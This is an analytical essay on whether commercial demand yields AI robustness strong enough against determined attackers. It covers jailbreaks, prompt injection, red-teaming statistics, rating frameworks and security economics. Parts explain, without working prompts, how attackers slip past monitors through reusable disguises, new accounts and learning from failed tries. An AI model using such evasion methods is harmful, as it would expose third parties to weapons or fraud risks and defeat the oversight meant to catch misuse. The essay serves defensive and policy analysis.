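# Product-grade and adversarial-grade safety: how far commercial funding takes AI robustness and reliability

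## The two standards and the argument that joins them

Companies that sell large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fund a lot of safety work for commercial reasons. Customers do not want a chatbot that invents court cases or an assistant that emails the wrong client, and some leave if such errors happen often. The dispute is over whether satisfying customers also produces a system that withstands people who set out to abuse it.

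Suppose an accountant asks a model about forty questions a day and occasionally gets a wrong answer. She checks the figures that matter and renews her subscription because the model saves her more time than she loses to its mistakes. Someone else wants the same model's help with a weapon, which the firm's safeguards are meant to block. He can fail 999 times and lose only an afternoon if the thousandth try works. A weakness that appears once in a thousand tries hardly affects the accountant, but it is enough for him because small chances add up over repeated attempts.

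*Product-grade* safety is good enough that ordinary users, who are not trying to cause failures, keep buying and using the product. *Adversarial-grade* safety is good enough to hold against a named class of attacker with a stated budget, or where one failure would be catastrophic. Neither label is an official grade. The definition includes the attacker and the budget because a rich enough attacker can get through nearly any defense, and the standard does not require perfection. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, proposed a similar bar in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would consider the problem solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could still trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade.

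The product-grade standard can also be high. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a surgical robot or a driverless car has to be very reliable before it is useful, so its buyers demand far more reliability than the accountant does.

Both standards describe how a system behaves. *Assurance*, by contrast, is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system behaves that way. A model might resist every attacker without anyone having enough evidence to know that it does.

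### Averages, attackers and rare disasters

The usual word here is "robustness", but people use it for three different demands. Delaney and colleagues use it for worst-case performance on anomalous inputs, whether or not anyone made those inputs on purpose. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) uses it for a model's ability to stay safe despite adversarial inputs, which requires an adversary. Many buyers mean that the product works most of the time. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

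Good average behaviour is the easiest to measure, because evaluators can collect the questions people really ask and count the bad answers. *Hallucination*, where a model presents a false statement as fact, mostly shows up in these ordinary questions. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) classify reliability problems as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. They note that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still miscount the objects in an image, or fail to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

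Average performance is a very poor guide to how well a system resists a deliberate attacker, who looks for the inputs on which it does worst. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, although KataGo's ordinary record would have made it look close to unbeatable. Go is a narrow game, and FAR.AI concedes that the result may not carry over, but the group chose Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

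A single failure would be catastrophic in some settings even if nobody attacks. Delaney and colleagues give the example of critical infrastructure, where operators will not know they need to step in if an AI system gives them a false picture of what is going on. A situation so rare that no test included it is enough to cause this. A fail-safe that halts the system in unfamiliar conditions would help, but in 2024 Delaney and colleagues still considered recognizing such conditions an unsolved problem.

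The term "adversarial-grade" covers both attackers and rare catastrophes. This is convenient but a little dangerous, because work on one may not help with the other. For example, a firm could halve its model's hallucinations without making the model any harder to break into.

### Attacks, and what firms put in their way

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks produce only a single toxic reply. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* is about *universal jailbreaks*, reusable ones that work on most harmful requests in a domain, which he compares to a recipe. His team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks models in cooperation with the companies that make them.

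In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions turn the agent against its own user. The difference from a jailbreak matters a great deal commercially, because the victim of a prompt injection is often the paying customer. A customer who uses a jailbreak to get help with a weapon is satisfied with the product, and the danger falls on everybody else. Economists would call this *third-party harm*, loss that falls on people who are neither the AI firm nor its customer, and a seller has no direct commercial reason to care about it.

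The firms respond in part with *safeguard classifiers*, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated using written rules about permitted and restricted content. The company's researchers, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, explain that they can adapt to a new threat by updating the rules. Classifiers also block harmless requests by mistake, such as a nursing student's question about a toxin. The student notices this *false refusal* at once, but not the attacks that the same classifier stopped.

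Firms test such defences by *red-teaming*, which means making authorised attempts to cause a system to fail so that its defenders find the weaknesses first. The more demanding version uses *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the attacker was and how many attempts they had. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get ten attempts.

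A single model can also have different grades of safety for different kinds of request. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on requests about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests. Davies rightly calls time-to-break a rough metric, but the difference is roughly thirtyfold, and he attributes it to companies' dedicated investment in defending against a narrow class of requests.

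The model does not have to stop every attack itself. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* asks how a firm could handle catastrophic misuse without solving adversarial robustness. A firm that watches for suspicious accounts and bans them might stop an attacker whom the model alone would have helped. It therefore makes more sense to apply the adversarial-grade standard to the whole service, as the firm runs it, than to the model alone.

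### Four premises

The case for outside money in this area runs as follows.

1. A firm buys safety until the next unit costs it more than it returns.
2. Ordinary users stop paying for improvement below the adversarial-grade level.
3. Other pressures (business customers, liability, insurers, governments, the firm's own convictions) do not close the gap.
4. Outside money can close part of it.

*Outside funders*, meaning philanthropies or public bodies that pay for safety work but do not sell the AI system, therefore still have a role in areas that industry already funds.

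That conclusion conflicts with a common rule of thumb among funders, to look for work that nobody else will pay for. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Robustness was the third-largest category, with ten papers, and they suspected that the firms had done more such work but left it unpublished to avoid helping attackers. They did not list robustness among the fields likely to stall without outside support. In 2023, FAR.AI had likewise judged that adversarial robustness was getting plenty of attention and making modest progress. But Delaney and colleagues made an exception for safety evaluations, with reasoning similar to the argument above. They thought outsiders should support evaluations however much the companies spend on them, because a company has reason to write tests that its own models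 will pass.

The "return" in premise 1 includes more than sales. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness as the incentives that lead a firm to do safety research. But if "return" is defined too broadly, nothing could count against the premise, since any expense can be called an investment in reputation. The premise becomes testable if returns are things one can count, such as revenue, contracts won or fines avoided. A firm that kept paying for a safeguard after its own accounts showed a loss on it, with rivals close behind, would then be a counterexample. Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, gives a reason to expect few such firms: AI companies are in an extremely competitive market and have an incentive to grow so that they can keep growing.

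Premise 1 also assumes that firms have to pay for resistance to attack. If models became robust just by getting larger, the gap would close without that spending. The speaker in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a FAR.AI talk, asked whether the first models able to do serious large-scale harm would still fall for simple jailbreaks, and thought the answer was far from obvious. In a public attack competition that Davies's team ran with the firm Gray Swan AI, more capable models did a little better. He attributes the much larger gains elsewhere to targeted spending.

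The claim about ordinary users is the one that commercial change could most easily make outdated, because it depends on where demand levels off, and that point can move. Delaney and colleagues expected robustness to be key to further commercialisation, because it lets firms sell into higher-stakes work, and they thought that fewer hallucinations could open new markets. FAR.AI expected the economic incentive to grow as companies deploy profitable but vulnerable systems. In an exchange in *ceselder's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, one participant calls alignment (here, getting a system to do what its user wants without harmful side effects) probably the biggest bottleneck on selling agents that use tools. Another replies that some essential research, such as work to prevent models from scheming against their developers, is unlikely to make AI more profitable.

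Prompt injection is the first place to look for a refutation, because the customer is the one harmed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that success rates for such attacks fell during 2025, but that decline does not yet amount to adversarial-grade safety. Proof that customers pay a premium for resistance to skilled attackers, and keep paying as it improves, would refute the premise for that class of product. Buyers would first have to be able to tell a resistant product from a weak one, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, lists companies' economic incentives among the obstacles to transparency.

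Premise 3 has the most ways to be wrong because it has to hold for all five pressures. The biological safeguards that slowed Davies's team down already fit it poorly, since hardly any ordinary customers asked for them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks that year, although most risk management remains voluntary. Something other than ordinary demand therefore led companies to add these safeguards. It may not have led them far enough, since Davies's team still broke every model it tried.

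Outside pressure can also be uneven. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares two channels that Anthropic runs for reporting jailbreaks. To report one that concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, people must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can report a jailbreak that concerns cyberattacks without signing one, and may publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. The open channel followed a reported US government decision to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that external pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. Their comparison covers only two programmes at one company, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. If they are right, the example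 supports both sides, because outside pressure does change what firms do, but on whichever risks happen to attract it.

There is also a structural reason to expect gaps. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts hold developers and governance bodies primarily responsible for addressing AI risks, but consider users and the affected public the most vulnerable. Premise 3 could be overturned in a given domain if independent red-teamers who had a stated budget and knew the defences failed to break a service that its maker had hardened without outside money. The premise could fail for biological weapons but hold for fraud, in which case the conclusion would survive only for fraud.

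Premise 4 can fail even if the gap is real and permanent. More money may not solve the problem. In IAPS's *Expert Survey*, 52 of 53 experts named at least one direction in reliability and security research as both important and tractable, and IAPS, a think tank, recommends direct public funding for the most promising ones. The experts' optimism is some evidence that the research can succeed, but it doesn't show that it will. Commercial suppliers may also solve the problem first. *AI safety needs startups*, a LessWrong post, argues that for-profit firms are better placed to catch jailbreaks as they happen and to build monitoring into sensitive industries. Non-profit funding may also be too small. *Why AI safety should be for profit* describes it as tiny compared with what companies can raise, and cites the FTX Future Fund, which granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months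 before it collapsed in 2022.

Displacement is harder to detect. If a foundation pays for a defence that a firm would have built the following quarter, it has mostly saved the firm money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard and pass them to every affected developer. This is less likely to displace firms' own work, because no single developer can credibly play that role. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still want participating firms to fund the rewards for researchers. The evidence against premise 4 would be a record of funded projects whose results firms either ignored or were about to produce themselves.

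## How to state and measure an assurance level

To tell whether firms stop short of the adversarial-grade standard, we need a way to state how far they have got. The word "robust" is too vague for this, because a specialist may need only an afternoon to break a safeguard that has held against amateurs for years. It has a definite meaning only when the speaker names the attacker, the attacker's budget and the harm that the safeguard should prevent.

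A reasonable safety claim can become impossible to meet if it leaves out the attacker's budget. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The article concludes that jailbreaks are permanent, which may well be right. But the adversarial-grade standard already allows for an attacker rich enough to get through, and the proof doesn't establish how much it costs to find a bypass.

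The harm matters because some harms require more help from the model than others. Redwood Research assumes that a group trying to build a biological weapon would need at least hundreds of queries (requests to the model). For cybercrime, it suggests that a firm might only need to keep the number of harmful queries to 100,000 or fewer to hold the damage under $100 million, because criminals can already hire human hackers and the model mainly makes that labour cheaper. A safeguard that lets through a thousand harmful queries could therefore be tolerable for cybercrime but disastrous for biological weapons.

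A usable claim is one that someone could try to refute. For example, it might state that ten experienced people with $1 million and six months have less than a 5% chance of getting enough help to build a particular kind of weapon.

### Many tries at a small chance

Suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 0.1% chance of success. A single attempt fails with probability 0.999, and a thousand independent attempts all fail with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

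1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A company could truthfully advertise a system as 99.9% safe if each attack had a 0.1% chance of success. With independent attempts, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 693 attempts and a 95% chance after about 3,000.

The 63% figure depends on the attempts being independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. If the attacker sends the same prompt a thousand times to a system that always responds identically, he has in effect made one attempt, and the calculation overstates his chance of success.

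Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, so a thief who guesses blindly needs about half a million tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, he needs at most sixty. An attacker gets similar feedback whenever a model's refusals reveal how close he came, and his thousandth attempt is then much more likely to succeed than his first. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the firm bans him before he finishes.

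Published success rates rarely contain enough information to separate these cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon by prompt injection 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. This result at least includes the number of attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16%, and an attacker with a thousand attacks would succeed about 79% of the time. But if a few of the test scenarios were easy to break and the rest impossible, the rate would still be 2.3% after a thousand attacks. The published rate is consistent with both possibilities, which imply very different levels of security.

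### How much a clean test record proves

Testers who have seen no failures have the reverse problem of working out how rare failures must be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if no failure occurs in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Three thousand clean trials support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. A claim of less than one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

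An AI company can afford three million queries, but somebody has to judge the responses. At a minute each, that takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 25 people. An automated grader is cheaper, but if it misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. The test results also apply to only one version of the system. Anthropic warns that the cyber classifiers on its Fable 5 model might change in response to feedback, and after any such change the old trials are weaker evidence about the new system.

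Money can solve most of these practical difficulties. A more basic problem is that the bound applies only to inputs like those the testers drew, and an attacker searches elsewhere, as KataGo's opponent did. If a system fails on one strange sentence, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who works out why the sentence succeeds can use it every time.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows the size of this error. FAR.AI built tools to combine more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (under 2%) and 231 of the expert-guided ones (46%) were universal jailbreaks, so testers who relied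 on the random attacks alone would have underestimated an expert's success rate by a factor of about 25.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak on the two strongest models. By the rule of three, the lack of any success in a thousand random attacks suggests that fewer than 0.3% of attacks assembled the same way would work on these models. This doesn't bound the success rate of an attacker with a new technique, and FAR.AI describes its own attacks as basic.

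In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, published papers on the limits of testing software whose failure could kill people, such as the controls of an airliner. Targets for such software can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than three centuries.

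Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a long record without failures is, by itself, weak evidence of future reliability. An observer who knows only that a program has run for a year without failing can give it about even odds of running another year without failing.

Multiplying the failure rates of stacked defences gives their joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. In that case, two layers that each fail once in a thousand will fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and that demonstrating it would take as much testing as the original problem. Their argument also applies to a classifier placed on top of a model trained to refuse, since a disguise that gets past one may get past the other. Confidence in very low failure rates has to come partly from other evidence, such as formal proof that a program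 meets its specification.

### A weak monitor over many queries

Repetition can also help the defender. Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness deserved more research and money because people could jailbreak models into helping with catastrophic misuse. In a reply that later became Redwood Research's post on the subject, Ryan Greenblatt said he thought a firm could manage most of the risk with models no more robust than Claude 2 and GPT-4, the leading systems of the time.

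His plan for biology starts by removing the dangerous material from the main model's training data. Customers who need a model with biology knowledge would have to show a passport to use a separate service. Several different AI monitors would check each exchange, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone the experts caught seeking help with a weapon or attempting a jailbreak would permanently lose access, and the firm would refer would-be bioterrorists to the FBI.

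O'Gara replied that attackers can get past automated monitors too, and that replacing them with people would be expensive. He imagined a subscriber who pays $20 and sends 300 queries a month. At 15 seconds a query and $5 an hour, reading them all would cost $6.25.

Greenblatt answered with a calculation. He assumed that the monitors flag only one harmless query in a thousand, so that people can read everything flagged, and that at this setting they catch a given dangerous query with a probability of just 5%, even when the user is skilled at evasion. A user who needs 100 dangerous queries gets them all through with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the firm catches him about 99.4% of the time.

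O'Gara accepted that a monitor this good was probably already possible, but noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a scheme. He also worried that models that accept images would be harder to defend.

The result depends heavily on how many queries the attacker needs. Davies similarly connects universal jailbreaks with harmful processes that take many interactions with a model. But Greenblatt acknowledges another possibility, in which a few really good answers, somewhere between one and 30, would be enough. He thinks this unlikely but calls it a possible crux. With the same 5% monitor, the chances are:

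| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of catching the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Independence is the most fragile assumption. A disguise that gets one query past the monitors will probably work for the next 99. If one attacker in five has found such a disguise, the firm can catch at most 80% of attackers, however many queries they send. Greenblatt's defence is to vary the monitors, for instance by hiding random parts of the text from some of them or paraphrasing it, so that no single disguise works on all of them.

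Greenblatt also wants to stop attackers from learning from failed attempts, so they should not find out that an attempt has failed until they have lost their accounts. An attacker could still practise on a copy built from openly available models. He would let his own red team do the same, and would consider the scheme sound only if several such teams found that even 50 varied queries would very probably get them caught.

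The ban also has to keep the user out. If a banned user can open another account, the monitors still catch him about once every 20 queries, but he needs only roughly five accounts to get 100 answers. The human readers also have to recognise dangerous queries. If they miss half of those that the monitors flag, the 99.4% falls to about 92%.

Even if every assumption holds, 99.4% is the chance of catching a single attacker. With 200 attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. Under Greenblatt's proposal, once more than three FBI investigations into attempted weapon-building were open, the firm would have to close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable. Monitoring does not help with models that anyone can download, because the firm does not see the queries.

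The calculation weakens one argument for robustness research, since a service can reach a high standard with fairly weak parts. But this approach shifts much of the burden onto customers. Legitimate biologists would have to provide a passport, let strangers read some of their queries and pay perhaps five times the usual price.

### Rates, hours, dollars and classes of attacker

Attack success rate is the most common scale because it is the easiest to compute. It works well for comparing two defences against one fixed set of attacks, but it is a poor statement of assurance because testers can lower it by adding weak attacks to the set.

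Davies's team measures expert hours to a universal jailbreak, which avoids this problem by recording how long skilled people took to succeed. The number depends on who the experts are and what they already know. A team that spent months breaking last year's model may need only an afternoon to break its successor, and the hours recorded for the new model would not include those months. Expert hours also become somewhat less meaningful as attackers automate the search.

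Stating an assurance level as a dollar cost allows for automation and makes companies easier to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that AI labs have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. A buyer cannot use these descriptions to choose between two companies.

The cost of an attack is harder to estimate when the search for one fails. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on two of the models, and its press release concludes that one would cost more than $14,200. That lower bound is a bit too high, because an unlucky search can exceed the typical cost without finding anything. If each dollar spent had the same chance of success, the rule of three would support an average cost above about $4,700, and only for that method of searching. Like estimates in hours, dollar figures can also leave out the attacker's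 years of training.

The think tank RAND took a different approach in its 2024 report on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and can train away its refusals. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers whom a company could probably keep out:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
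3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
5. Those organisations' top-priority operations.

RAND also described the people, time and money available to each class of attacker, which is very close to the form that the adversarial-grade standard requires. But a claim to have reached the fifth level is hard to test. A company can hire people to imitate a criminal gang, but it cannot easily arrange a top-priority attack by a foreign intelligence service, so the claim rests largely on expert judgement about which protections would stop one.

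### Grading the jailbreak instead of the system

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards and was open for comment until 21 December, Kumari reports in *Explained*. The framework rates known jailbreaks, so a system without one gets no rating, whether because the system is very strong or because nobody has looked hard.

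Raters score four components from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
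| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by skilled people | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Raters add severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other components can change that rating. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings while the draft is open for comment.

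The design closely resembles an earlier proposal by Anthropic. Resilient Cyber dates the first outline to 30 June 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was redeploying Fable 5 after the suspension. Tom's Hardware dates the fuller proposal to July and calls it strikingly similar to the Forum's version. It notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it has no confirmation that the company helped write the Forum's version.

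Anthropic's draft uses almost the same four components and adds them up to give one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters may raise the calculated level, for example if the company has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have, scoring stops at CJS-0.

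Under this last rule, a jailbreak's grade can change even if the model does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have received a serious grade. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Tom's Hardware also treats the moving baseline as an important feature of the Forum's framework, so a zero in 2026 will probably not mean the same as a zero in 2028.

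The moving baseline makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, because a jailbreak is less urgent if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. But it is a serious flaw in a measure of assurance, because a company's grades can improve when its safeguards have not. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak protection, jailbreaks of other companies' models are graded as less severe, even though attackers now have more help available. Tracking progress over several years would require recording the date and baseline with each grade, along with a measure that does not depend on rivals, such as the cost of finding the jailbreak.

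The baseline also matters in disputes with governments. Resilient Cyber reports that the US export controls that led to Fable 5's suspension followed a jailbreak Amazon researchers allegedly found. Anthropic's own tests then showed that several less capable models could reproduce the behaviour, which would lower the score for capability gain on either scale. The argument may be sound, but it came from the company whose model was restricted.

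Resilient Cyber doubts that AI labs will have enough credibility if they maintain the scale on which others judge their models. It prefers an independent home such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project.

He also draws on the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale for software flaws that inspired Anthropic's proposal. Organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide what to repair first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine did. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. Jailbreak grades could have the same problem, because the same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency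 in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

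## Why a firm might stop at what users notice

Even a company that could measure its safeguards perfectly would have to decide when to stop paying for better ones. Economists were studying this decision for ordinary computer security about two decades before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The best-known treatment, Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), amounts to premise 1 in mathematical form.

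The vulnerability *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. The loss *L* is what a successful attack would cost the firm, multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. The firm chooses *z*, its extra spending on security. Each additional dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and no amount brings it to zero. To minimize the total of expected losses and security costs, a firm will keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected losses by exactly a dollar.

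Gordon and Loeb solve the problem for two families of breach function, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the extra security.

### A worked example

Suppose that someone is certain to attack, and that spending $z million cuts the chance of a breach to 0.5/(1 + z). If a breach costs $L million, the total to minimise is

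0.5L/(1 + z) + z,

which is lowest at z = √(0.5L) − 1. The answer depends on whose losses go into L:

| Losses counted | L | Best spend | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $200 million | $9 million | 5% |
| Everyone's | $20 billion | $99 million | 0.5% |

The firm stops at $9 million because spending another $1 million would lower the chance of a breach only from 5% to about 4.5%. That reduction is worth $0.9 million to the firm, but $91 million to everyone together. If the firm spent $99 million, the extra $90 million would reduce society's expected loss by $900 million but the firm's own by only $9 million, leaving the firm $81 million worse off than if it had stopped. In this example, the gap between product-grade and adversarial-grade safety arises without anyone being careless or making a mistake.

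Because of the square root, a firm that bears 1% of the total loss leaves the risk about ten times as high as it should be, while one that bears 25% leaves it about twice as high. Making firms bear more of the damage therefore helps most when they bear very little to begin with.

The 37% figure is an upper limit, and the best spend is often far below it. The firm in the example spends 9% of its expected loss, and the best spend for society is only 1% of the expected loss to everyone. The limit also depends on security improving smoothly with spending. If a $99 million fix would remove a $100 million expected loss and nothing cheaper worked, the firm should buy it.

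Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so the $20 billion row applies their formula outside its intended range. They assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and note that a risk-averse firm would spend more. For that reason, the table probably understates how much spending society should want.

Under the second family of functions, protecting something very vulnerable can cost so much that the firm does best to spend nothing extra on it. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. If jailbreak resistance works this way, a company that expects experts to get through regardless could rationally put its whole budget into stopping amateurs.

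In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to losses that fall on others. They showed that counting these losses raises the best amount to spend by at most 37% of the losses' expected value. In the example, the expected loss to others is $9.9 billion, so the increase could be as much as about $3.6 billion, though it is actually $90 million. The result confirms that a firm will underspend if it ignores losses to others, but calculating by how much requires an estimate of the breach function, which is hard to make for AI safeguards.

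### Who bears the loss

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) describes an early test of how much this matters, involving cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries surely differed in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason not to judge a firm's safety by its security budget.

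An AI firm loses money when its product harms buyers, because they can leave. It can also advertise that it prevents such harm. OpenAI tells business customers that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. The test covers mishaps such as exposing confidential information or deleting data.

Buyers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian. People might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

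Firms are therefore likely to come closest to the right level where the buyer suffers the harm and soon notices it, as when an agent enters an invoice wrongly. They are likely to do worse where the buyer suffers but may never find out why, as when a prompt injection gets an agent to leak a client's files. The largest shortfall will probably be in safeguards against customers who want to harm others.

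By the same reasoning, firms will sometimes spend more on safety than is best for society. Suppose a chatbot's offensive replies do $2 million of real harm but cost its maker $50 million in customers who move to a rival. Most of that $50 million is the rival's gain, so it isn't a loss to society. With the breach function from the example, the firm would spend $4 million on preventing such replies, although the best amount for society is zero. If the firm chose a crude filter, it would also harm users by refusing legitimate requests.

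Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, predicts another kind of overshoot, in which a vendor spends too much on limiting the damage from attacks and too little on deterring them. In this model, customers can also invest in security, and the vendor makes this mistake even when it is liable for all damages. Lam finds that a minimum standard combined with partial liability can correct this. The model is about software in general, but the closest equivalent for an AI company would be to patch reported jailbreaks quickly while doing too little to make them hard to find.

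Published research only weakly supports these predictions. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, or hallucinations. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons to avoid research that might hurt sales. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial motives can hardly explain most of the neglect. Hallucinations also hurt buyers, so by the argument above firms should be working hard on them. Paper counts are a poor guide to spending, though, and firms may be doing this work without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep findings internal.

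### Security that buyers cannot see

Even when the buyer would be the victim, a firm can charge more for better security only if buyers can recognise it. Anderson explains the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". In this example, 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

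The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a secure agent is worth $30 a month to a business and costs $25 to run, while an insecure one is worth $10 and costs $5. If buyers can't tell them apart and offer $20 for either, the maker of the secure agent loses $5 a month on every customer, while the maker of the insecure one earns $15 until buyers find out. Both firms may have wanted to build the secure agent, but neither could sell it for $20 without losing money.

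An independent evaluation would help, but who pays for it matters. Under the Orange Book, an early American standard for secure computer systems, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under a later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, vendors paid the evaluators, so they could shop around for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are a biased sample, since few people dispute a good evaluation. But an AI company that hires its own red-teamers has the same incentive to choose undemanding ones.

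The lemons story assumes that sellers know how good their products are. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, argues that sellers are as ignorant as buyers. It cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post acknowledges that the survey doesn't settle the matter. The survey mostly concerns companies that use security controls, so it is better evidence that buyers are ignorant than that sellers are.

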